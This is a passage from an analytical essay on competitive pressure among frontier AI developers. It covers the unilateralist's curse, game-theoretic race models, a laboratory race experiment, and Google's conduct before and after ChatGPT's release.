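| 10 | 65% |

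A sole leader can therefore withhold a dangerous model effectively, because nobody else has one to release. Withholding becomes less effective as others catch up. Once four rivals have equally capable models, a company that rightly refuses to release prevents the harm only if all four refuse too, which happens 66% of the time. The risk also grows with each dangerous model. Over three such models, a sole leader would wrongly release at least one 27% of the time, while at least one of five companies would do so 79% of the time.

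Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. But staff at a magazine, the *Progressive*, believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than good. They worked out the mechanism and published it, so the governments' restraint could no longer keep it secret.

The same arithmetic is uncomfortable for a sole leader that prefers caution. Suppose a release would do good, and each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If five companies can release, the public goes without only if all five make that mistake, a chance of one in 100,000. With a sole leader the chance is 10%, and nobody corrects the mistake until a rival catches up. This supports a duty on the leader to check its refusals as carefully as its releases, perhaps by asking outsiders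 to review them.

One remedy is for each company to demand a larger margin of safety when more companies could act. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true value of an action varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that the error in each estimate of it has the same standard deviation. If only one person can act, they should do so when their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only when their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only when it is above 1. So developers should become more cautious as their rivals catch up, although the commercial cost of waiting is likely to rise at the same time.

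Companies could also share evidence or vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). The pause held until they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in February 1975.

It is less clear who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never developed the ability because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among frontier AI developers would leave out researchers who refuse to build frontier models, along with everyone else whom a release would affect. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also raises a concern about helping already powerful groups coordinate, such as a cartel of mafia bosses. AI companies that met to agree on when to release models could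 use the same meetings to keep prices up.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that the curse is often not a serious problem because institutions tend to catch individual mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because later trials are meant to find any dangers. But Armstrong thought the curse mattered for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected future AI to involve all three. He also singled out large technology companies, which can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may struggle to withdraw it.

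A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without wider approval. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice to conform, since much progress came from dissenters. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would probably have voted against leaking them. This is a good objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker for AI releases because Ellsberg acted against strong pressure to keep quiet, while an AI company usually makes money by releasing.

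That money also affects the arithmetic, because the model assumes that nobody acts out of self-interest. If commercial hopes raised each company's chance of wrongly judging a release safe from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of five companies would go ahead with the release would rise from 41% to 67%.

The 41% figure also depends on the companies making errors independently, and they probably don't. Frontier developers hire from one another, train similar kinds of models and use many of the same tests, so they could all overlook the same danger. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would be 10%, the same as for one company. If they shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 25%. Their decisions do sometimes differ, as when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic restricted Mythos, but that could reflect different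 safeguards rather than different views of the risk.

When developers make the same errors in judging safety, a rival is less likely to release what the leader holds back, but the rival's second opinion is also less useful. If every company runs the same inadequate test, they can all agree that a dangerous model is safe, and a vote among them won't reveal the problem. An outside evaluator using different methods would have a better chance of finding it.

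## When does a leader race and when does it slow down? The formal models

A company deciding whether to wait has to guess what its rivals will do in the meantime, and they have to guess what it will do. Economists and political scientists have modeled this problem for cases where haste can cause a disaster that hurts every competitor, a danger that the economics of ordinary product launches leaves out. These models offer a way to test the argument's last premise, that having a lead does nothing to relieve the pressure to act.

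### How much caution a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

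A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. For the team, a rival's success is therefore as good as its own when e is 0 and as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Capability and safety have the same units, so a gap in capability can be converted into time. If developing a system with full precautions takes ten months longer than with none, a capability gap of 0.2 equals a two-month lead.

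Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is Δ ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e) × s. It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ / e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With an enmity of 0.8, and ten months as the cost of complete precautions, the results are:

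| Lead over the second team | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 2 months | 0.25 | 75% |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 50% |
| 8 months or more | 1 | 0% |

A leader two months ahead can't be more careful without giving the second team an incentive to overtake it. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team could win with a safety of just under 0.3. Winning would be worth about 0.3 to the second team, compared with 0.1 for losing.

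In this model the last premise is false. The leader cuts corners only because the follower is close, and it cuts fewer as its lead grows. Adding competitors raises the risk of disaster, because the top two of many teams are usually closer in capability than the top two of a few. If capabilities are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

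Making defeat less painful has the same effect as lengthening the lead. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model and shows that it works like a reduction in enmity. Suppose the winner must give half its prize to causes that every team values at 60% of winning the prize. An enmity of 0.8 then has the effect of 0.5, and a leader two months ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.25.

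The exact percentages shouldn't be taken seriously. A tie leads to certain disaster only because the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference, and because each team chooses its precautions only once. Later models relax both assumptions.

### When teams don't know who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled the case where each team knows only its own capability, which is closer to a real developer's position. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of c / (1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where c is its capability and e is the enmity between the teams. A strong team is careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team takes more risk.

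When enmity is 1, a leader with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75 if it can't see its rival's capability. If it can see that the rival is at 1.4, it lowers safety to 0.1. If it can see that the rival is only at 0.2, it chooses complete safety. Knowing the rival's capability therefore makes the leader safer when the gap is wide and less safe when it is narrow.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities ranging evenly from 0 to 2, the average chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public. But making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them secret when enmity is low and precautions slow a team down a lot compared with differences in capability.

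*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the earlier model. Of two competing states, the one with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a higher score helps. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

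Luck makes both sides more careful, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. Luck also changes the effect of information. In one example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the harm of discovering a narrow one.

Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as most new language models are. But the lead has changed so often since 2024 that a small advantage doesn't seem to settle the contest. If m is low, a leader only weeks ahead has less reason to cut corners than the table above suggests.

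The race to build intercontinental missiles in the 1950s shows that secrecy can make a leader race because it doesn't know it is ahead. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built faster. When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This is one of several cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues chose to illustrate their model, so it isn't an independent test.

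A leader's caution also achieves less if a follower can cause the disaster. In the basic model, only the winner's precautions matter. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the loser's precautions matter too, both states became less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other. AI probably resembles this second version, since a system built by a company in third place can still cause a disaster.

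### When the follower gambles

A rival that is some way behind can be more dangerous than an equal one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) shows how this happens in a model that is unusually close to a deployment decision. Two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of it to try to win a decisive advantage. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but if the state deploying it doesn't yet understand it well, it is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

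*Safety Not Guaranteed* mainly shows that the effect of a gap on safety depends on enmity and the follower's capability. If enmity is moderate, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower won't use a risky version unless it catches up, so a gap is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it deploys a version it barely understands while still behind, and the danger falls if it catches up.

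A much simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that, on a scale of how bad each outcome is for the follower, its own win counts as 0, the leader's win as e (the follower's enmity) and a disaster as 1. If the follower waits, the leader will certainly win. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing to the leader. Deploying is better for the follower if 0.2 + 0.5 × e is less than e, which means an enmity above 0.4. For a weaker follower with only a 5% chance of winning and the same chance of causing a disaster, deploying is better only if enmity is above 0.8.

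This creates a pressure on the leader that the earlier models lack. If the follower is about to gamble, the leader may deploy early to win before the follower can cause a disaster. A somewhat longer lead doesn't relieve this pressure unless it makes the follower's gamble hopeless.

When enmity is lower, the leader can wait. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, where enmity is 0.3, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version of the technology they can build if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the follower can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can hold back too, and until one state has fully mastered the technology, deployment begins only if the follower catches up.

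In the same example, a technical safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each attempt safer, but it would also lead both states to deploy at once. When the model allows several outcomes, these figures describe the safest one, so real rivals could do worse.

Agreements may work best when the gap between leader and follower is moderate, because narrow and wide gaps can both cause trouble. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. They find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

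### Choosing a speed as the race goes on

Companies can keep adjusting their speed as they watch each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

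There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk doesn't fall as the frontier moves further ahead. Until then, each firm earns profits at a rate of

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is greater than β. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm multiplies its profits by about 7.4 when it gains one unit of capability, and its profits fall by 63% when its rival gains one. If both gain a unit, both firms' profits grow about 2.7 times.

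Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader chooses whether to stop at once or race a little further before letting it do so. If the firms are only moderately above the threshold once they are level, they wait for safety to catch up and then advance together along the threshold at speed g.

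Each pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Whether that is so depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant level of risk that would make racing from the threshold exactly as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does. There are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
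- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In both expressions, 1 − g is how much faster a racing firm moves than a pacing one. When both firms race, the extra speed raises their profits at a rate of α − β, because each firm's progress hurts the other. When one firm speeds up alone, its profits rise at the higher rate α. So at some levels of risk, the pair would do better if both slowed down, but neither firm would gain by slowing down alone.

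With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. An effective hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster in the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, and a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance. If the firms start level on the threshold and discount future profits at a rate of 3, each firm's total expected profits, per unit of its starting profit rate, are:

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | What is stable |
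|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing but can get stuck in a race. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader at a capability of 0.20, exactly on the safety threshold, and a follower at 0.10. Suppose the follower will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety until the follower catches up and then races again, it gets 0.3396. If it races from the start, it gets 0.3448, so it races.

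The difference is only 1.5%, and in this range the leader's choice depends more on what it believes about the follower than on the technology. If the leader expects the follower to slow down after catching up, slowing is worth 0.370 by the same calculation, about 7% more than racing. A leader that put the chance of that cooperation above roughly 17% would therefore do better to slow down.

### Why a large lead can be a reason to race

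Applying the same calculation to other leads shows that a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would start by racing, though it might stop later. Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss this result, which again assumes that the follower will cooperate once it catches up. Slowing down immediately is worth 0.370 with a lead of 0.1, 0.353 with a lead of 0.2, and 0.344 with a lead of 0.3, where it is worth slightly less than racing.

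The opposite happens in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a bigger gap never makes the leader less careful and a careful leader still wins. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, the leader has to give up its whole lead before the two firms can pace together. That takes three times as long with a lead of 0.3 as with a lead of 0.1, and the leader's profits don't grow in the meantime.

The last premise of the argument and its opposite are therefore both too strong as general claims. A lead relieves pressure if the leader can be careful and still stay ahead. If being careful means losing the lead, a longer lead can increase the pressure because the leader has more to lose.

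The leader also keeps racing when the safety threshold is far behind the frontier. During a pause, existing models remain risky until the threshold catches up, which takes two units of time for every unit of distance when g = 1/2. The leader would give up growth throughout that time and might still suffer the disaster. A slowdown is therefore easiest to sustain before capability gets far ahead of safety, though it may also seem least necessary then.

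These figures are illustrations, because Fudenberg and Koh didn't estimate α, β or g from real companies. Their formulas also hold only if firms' discount rate is higher than the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. No company uses a discount rate as high as Anthropic's revenue growth rate in 2026. The model can describe a market after growth has slowed, but it may understate how expensive a pause feels during a boom.

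### Hidden progress makes restraint fragile

In the basic model, each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can then build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival finds out.

Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever deployed capability is above the threshold, and the other values stay the same. Pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm. Their formula gives these values for secretly racing instead:

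| Time before the rival can see it | Value of secretly racing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

Pacing holds only if the delay before the rival responds is shorter than about 0.61. With a longer delay, the cheating firm gets too far ahead for the response to cancel its gain. This limit depends on the level of risk. When risk is low, pacing fails even without a delay, and when risk is high, it holds however long the delay is, because the danger is enough to deter racing.

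This is compatible with the earlier finding that teams are often safer when they can't see each other's capabilities, because the two results answer different questions. Armstrong and colleagues ask how careful a team is in a race it can't avoid, and they find that it is less careful when it knows a rival is close. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms can avoid the race, which requires each to be able to check that the other isn't racing. They suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track internal research.

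A company that keeps its best models in-house for months may therefore not persuade its rivals to slow down, because they can't tell whether it is showing restraint or trying to get ahead in secret.

### How slowly can a leader go and stay ahead?

A leader doesn't always have to choose between racing and losing its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper about verifying restraint between countries, gives a simple equation for how the gap changes. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader, which economists call diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month. If the leader's speed is v and the gap is G, then

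monthly change in G = v − a − δ × G.

The gap settles at (v − a) / δ, so the follower never overtakes as long as the leader's speed, v, is at least the speed of the follower's own research, a. The follower's total progress can be much faster than a while it is learning from the leader, but this diffusion fades as there is less left to learn.

Suppose both countries advance by one point a month and the leader is six points ahead. Of the follower's monthly point, 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, so δ is about 0.13. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice as long as the six-month lead implied by the original pace. If the leader continues at half speed, the gap shrinks towards 2.25 points but never closes. If it continues at a tenth of its original speed, the follower eventually overtakes it.

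Slowing down shrinks the leader's lead, even if it stays ahead, and so limits how long it could stop later without being caught. Once the gap has shrunk to 2.25 points, the follower would need only about seven months to catch up if the leader stopped.

Gan also models a case in which AI speeds up research and computing power keeps growing. The follower is again six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The leader can stay ahead by putting less than 1% of its computing power into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause, it falls to 27%.

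These numbers favour waiting, but they depend on guesses. A scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is Gan's source for the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a single leader racing at full speed. The high share of diffusion follows from those choices, not from measurement. The calculation also assumes that the danger ends for everyone once either country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human experts.

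Slowing down at the wrong time can also backfire. In the same calculation, some domestic limits make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one worldwide. These limits slow the leader late, when both countries' systems are already very capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

The result applies least well to rivals within one country. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up with a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. American frontier companies are closer together than that, and several of them have large computing budgets. Each therefore has much less room to slow down relative to the others than the United States might have relative to China.

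Even a constant gap gives less protection the longer a joint pause lasts, because a country that later cheats has more computing power than it had at the start. Gan calculates that the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the beginning of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

### A race can happen without a leader

Competitors can race hard even when none of them is ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical companies that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A company that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Its speed also adds to a risk of catastrophe that all three share, but it considers only its own part of the damage.

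When the three companies race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the pace that maximises their joint gains, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. If only one company adopted the slower pace, the others would slow down only part of the way, and the risk would fall by much less.

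Gan attributes most of the racing to the contest for the prize. Removing the contest first removes more than 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the two causes are removed in both possible orders and the results averaged, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference. Its share is high partly because Gan set the companies' sensitivity to the contest at whatever level made them choose to spend half their computing power on research. With a lower starting risk of 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

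The companies in this model have no lead to lose, so they race in the hope of gaining one. Gan shows this with an extreme case in which every company publishes its findings immediately. None can get ahead, so all three slow to the coordinated pace. A real leader might have raced just as hard from second place, so someone watching it race could easily be wrong to conclude that its lead was the cause.

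### From development to release

Most of these models are about how fast or how carefully competitors develop AI, and none describes a company that has finished an AI system and is deciding when to sell it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the winning team uses its AI as soon as it has built it. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, capability produces profit and danger immediately, and in the version with a delay, firms deploy automatically when the delay ends. Gan leaves sales to customers out of the companies' payoff. Only Stafford and colleagues let a player hold back something it could use, and their players are states seeking a decisive advantage over an enemy.

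Applying the models to release therefore needs a further argument, and its strength depends on the kind of deployment. It is strongest for internal use in AI research, because delaying that use lowers the leader's speed v in the gap equation and shrinks its lead.

Delaying only general release leaves v about the same and may lower δ, so the lead may even grow. In these models, a leader has reason to hurry mainly because it will otherwise lose its lead. That reason doesn't apply to this kind of delay unless the lost sales or customer data slow its research.

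Delaying release also protects against some risks more than others. It prevents criminals from misusing a model, because that danger begins with release. But a developer can lose control of a model during training or internal use, so a company could delay every public launch without reducing that risk.

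## Are those who fall behind under more pressure than those ahead?

In several of the formal models, the competitor that is behind has more reason to take risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower races until it catches up. The competitors in these models calculate correctly, but real people may not. A laboratory game can show how people respond to being ahead or behind when everyone has the same rules.

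### A race for a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

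Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Two players who chose Safe earned one point each, and two who chose Unsafe earned two each. If one player chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 points and the Unsafe player 2.4. But choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. For example, someone who chose Unsafe half the time in the 60% version had a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

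In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, players who never change their choice can expect these earnings in points:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One always Unsafe, one always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | 109.4 and 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | 48.6 and 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | 12.2 and 5.4 |

In the two riskier versions, both players do much better if both stay Safe. But a player can beat a rival who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe just once, earning 10.4 points over nine rounds plus the whole prize. Even in the 90% version, one Unsafe round carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

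Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected more Safe choices in the 90% version than in the 60% version, and they expected a player's general attitude to risk to predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

Earlier theory also suggested a difference between the two versions. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) modelled a population of competitors who copy the most successful strategies. Unsafe competitors move s times as fast as safe ones. When the prize is large and close, everyone is better off developing safely if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, but competitors learn to do so only if it is above 1 − 1/(3s). At the experiment's speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. The model therefore predicts that competitors will race at a 60% risk, even though they would all be better off developing safely, and will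 develop safely at a 90% risk.

The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions, and their attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices.

In the 10% version, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% version is statistically significant, though one caption in the paper reverses its direction. The lower risk may not be the only cause. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the 10% version later, and South Africans made up 69% of its players but only 23% of those in the 60% version.

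### Did being ahead make players more careful?

The result in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis done after the study's hypotheses had failed. A regression on 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round onwards estimated how the odds of choosing Unsafe depended on a player's position and on what both players had done in the previous round.

When the regression also includes each player's first choice, the coefficient for being one step further ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), which lowers a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 43%. Without the first choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and is not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

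Both coefficients apply only when both players have just chosen Safe. If the player has just chosen Unsafe, the regression adds 0.466 to the effect of being ahead, which makes it slightly positive. Adding up the coefficients for each situation gives:

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead | Chance of Unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
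| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

The paper doesn't test whether the last three totals differ from zero, and they may not. But players chose Unsafe 58% of the time, so both can have chosen Safe in at most about 42% of rounds. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single effect of position for all situations, it was 0.106 without the first choice and 0.065 with it. Neither estimate is significant at the 5% level, and both point towards slightly more Unsafe play by those ahead. The title therefore claims more than the data support. Being ahead may have made players more careful after a round in which both chose Safe, but it had no clear calming effect overall.

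Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour in this game. Each player gained one step per round, plus half a step for each Unsafe choice, so a player who was one step ahead had chosen Unsafe two more times than the rival. The paper reports that winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers, but under these rules an outright winner must have chosen Unsafe more often than the rival.

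Players who prefer Unsafe would tend to get ahead and then keep choosing it, which could hide a real tendency for a lead to make players choose Unsafe less often. Including the first choice in the regression removes only part of this problem. A better experiment would give a randomly chosen player a head start. It would also more closely resemble the situation of an AI company that is ahead because its researchers are better, not because it skipped safety tests.

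Players' choices were more clearly associated with the rival's behaviour. Players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to choose Unsafe next if their rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002), which corresponds to a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe rising to 65%. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that even this association may not be causal, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

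They also simulated a population with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that started with either Safe or Unsafe and then copied the rival's last choice. The simulation roughly reproduced the differences between the versions of the game. But none of the strategies takes account of who is ahead, so the simulation can't show that position matters. It also fitted the data best when points earned barely influenced which strategies the simulated players adopted. A strategy that earned 50 points more than another had only a 62% chance of replacing it in a comparison, compared with 50% by pure chance.

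### What a game with small stakes can show

Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5. A game like this can show whether people react to a rival's behaviour when everyone has the same information and incentives, which companies never do, but not how strongly a company would react. People may take more risks with a few pounds than a board would with billions, but they also lose very little by coming second.

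The game differs from the AI industry in several ways that affect the result. Players could see exactly how far ahead they were and how often their rival had taken risks, while AI companies have to guess. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas a company that causes a disaster bears only part of the damage and so may be more willing to take the risk.

The rule that losers can't suffer a setback matters most here because it makes Unsafe carry little risk for anyone who expects to lose. In the 90% version, it can even make losing attractive. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who also always chooses Unsafe can expect 6.8 points over nine rounds. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe afterwards stays half a step behind and collects 16.6 points without any risk. A real AI company can cause harm even if it loses, so a follower's recklessness would be more dangerous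 than it was in the game.

Evidence from sport involves much higher stakes. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), the economists Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero studied professional weightlifters, who have to announce the weight they will attempt. Athletes just behind the leaders took more risk than the leaders, while those much further down took less. This fits the formal models in which a follower gambles only if it has a realistic chance of winning. But weightlifters who attempt too much mainly endanger their own results, and they and their coaches have years of practice at judging the odds.

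### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google is the best-known example of an AI developer that was both ahead and behind within a short time. In January 2020, its researchers described a chatbot called Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. Human judges found 79% of Meena's replies sensible and specific, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the other chatbots tested. Google didn't even offer a public demonstration, citing the difficulty of making the model safe and unbiased.

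Google's next conversational model, LaMDA, followed in May 2021. The researchers reported in 2022 that further training had made LaMDA's answers safer and more factual, though still not as good as people's. That August, Google began letting some members of the public try it, only in a few restricted demonstrations. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two engineers behind these chatbots, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for wider access and met resistance from executives. They left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

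OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a Google staff meeting two weeks later, according to CNBC, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, answered that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more conservatively, because people expect correct answers from it.

Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot could replace some of the profit it already earned from search (Arrow's replacement effect). More than 80% of its revenue came from advertising, most of it alongside search results, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. Google's stated concerns about safety and reputation may have been sincere, but waiting also protected its main business.

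Google's behaviour changed within weeks. In December, The New York Times reported that its management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. In January, the newspaper reported that Google planned to present more than 20 new products that year, speed up ethical reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

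Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tested Bard before its release found serious faults, and that one called it a pathological liar. Bloomberg also reported that the head of Google's AI ethics reviews overruled colleagues who thought Bard wasn't ready. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided on a limited, experimental launch.

Bard initially ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, the model family that Google had kept from general release for almost two years. The technology had improved somewhat in that time, but the bigger change was that a rival now had a popular product. This suggests that Google lowered its standards because it had fallen behind. The case involves only one company, but it is much better evidence about companies than the laboratory game.

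The years before ChatGPT are harder to interpret. Google had a strong claim to be ahead in early 2022. Its PaLM model, announced that April, beat earlier large models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, on 28 of 29 language tasks. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and kept it private until March 2023. By the time ChatGPT appeared, Google had probably lost its lead in the underlying models without knowing it.

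Google also seems to have underestimated how valuable a public chatbot would be. So did OpenAI, which released ChatGPT as a research preview and was surprised by the demand. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users, while Google reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini, Bard's successor. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, and later products account for much of the difference, but they suggest that being first gave OpenAI an advantage that lasted for years.

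Google had a lead and felt little pressure to deploy, partly because it didn't recognise what it could lose by waiting. If its executives had expected 100 million people to sign up for a chatbot within two months, they might well have released one earlier. No frontier developer could make the same mistake today, and by autumn 2026 Google was releasing flagship models within days of its rivals. Its patience before 2022 is therefore weak evidence that a leader today would feel free to wait. Its haste afterwards is better evidence about the pressure on followers, because by then it knew what it could lose by waiting.

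A company can feel pressure to deploy before anyone has overtaken it. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's executives hurried ChatGPT out partly because they worried that rivals would release chatbots first. A company that expects to lose its lead soon may behave much like one that is already behind.

### OpenAI's rule about less careful rivals

Some developers' safety rules take their rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release and, if the model is dangerous enough, before further development. OpenAI added in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements."

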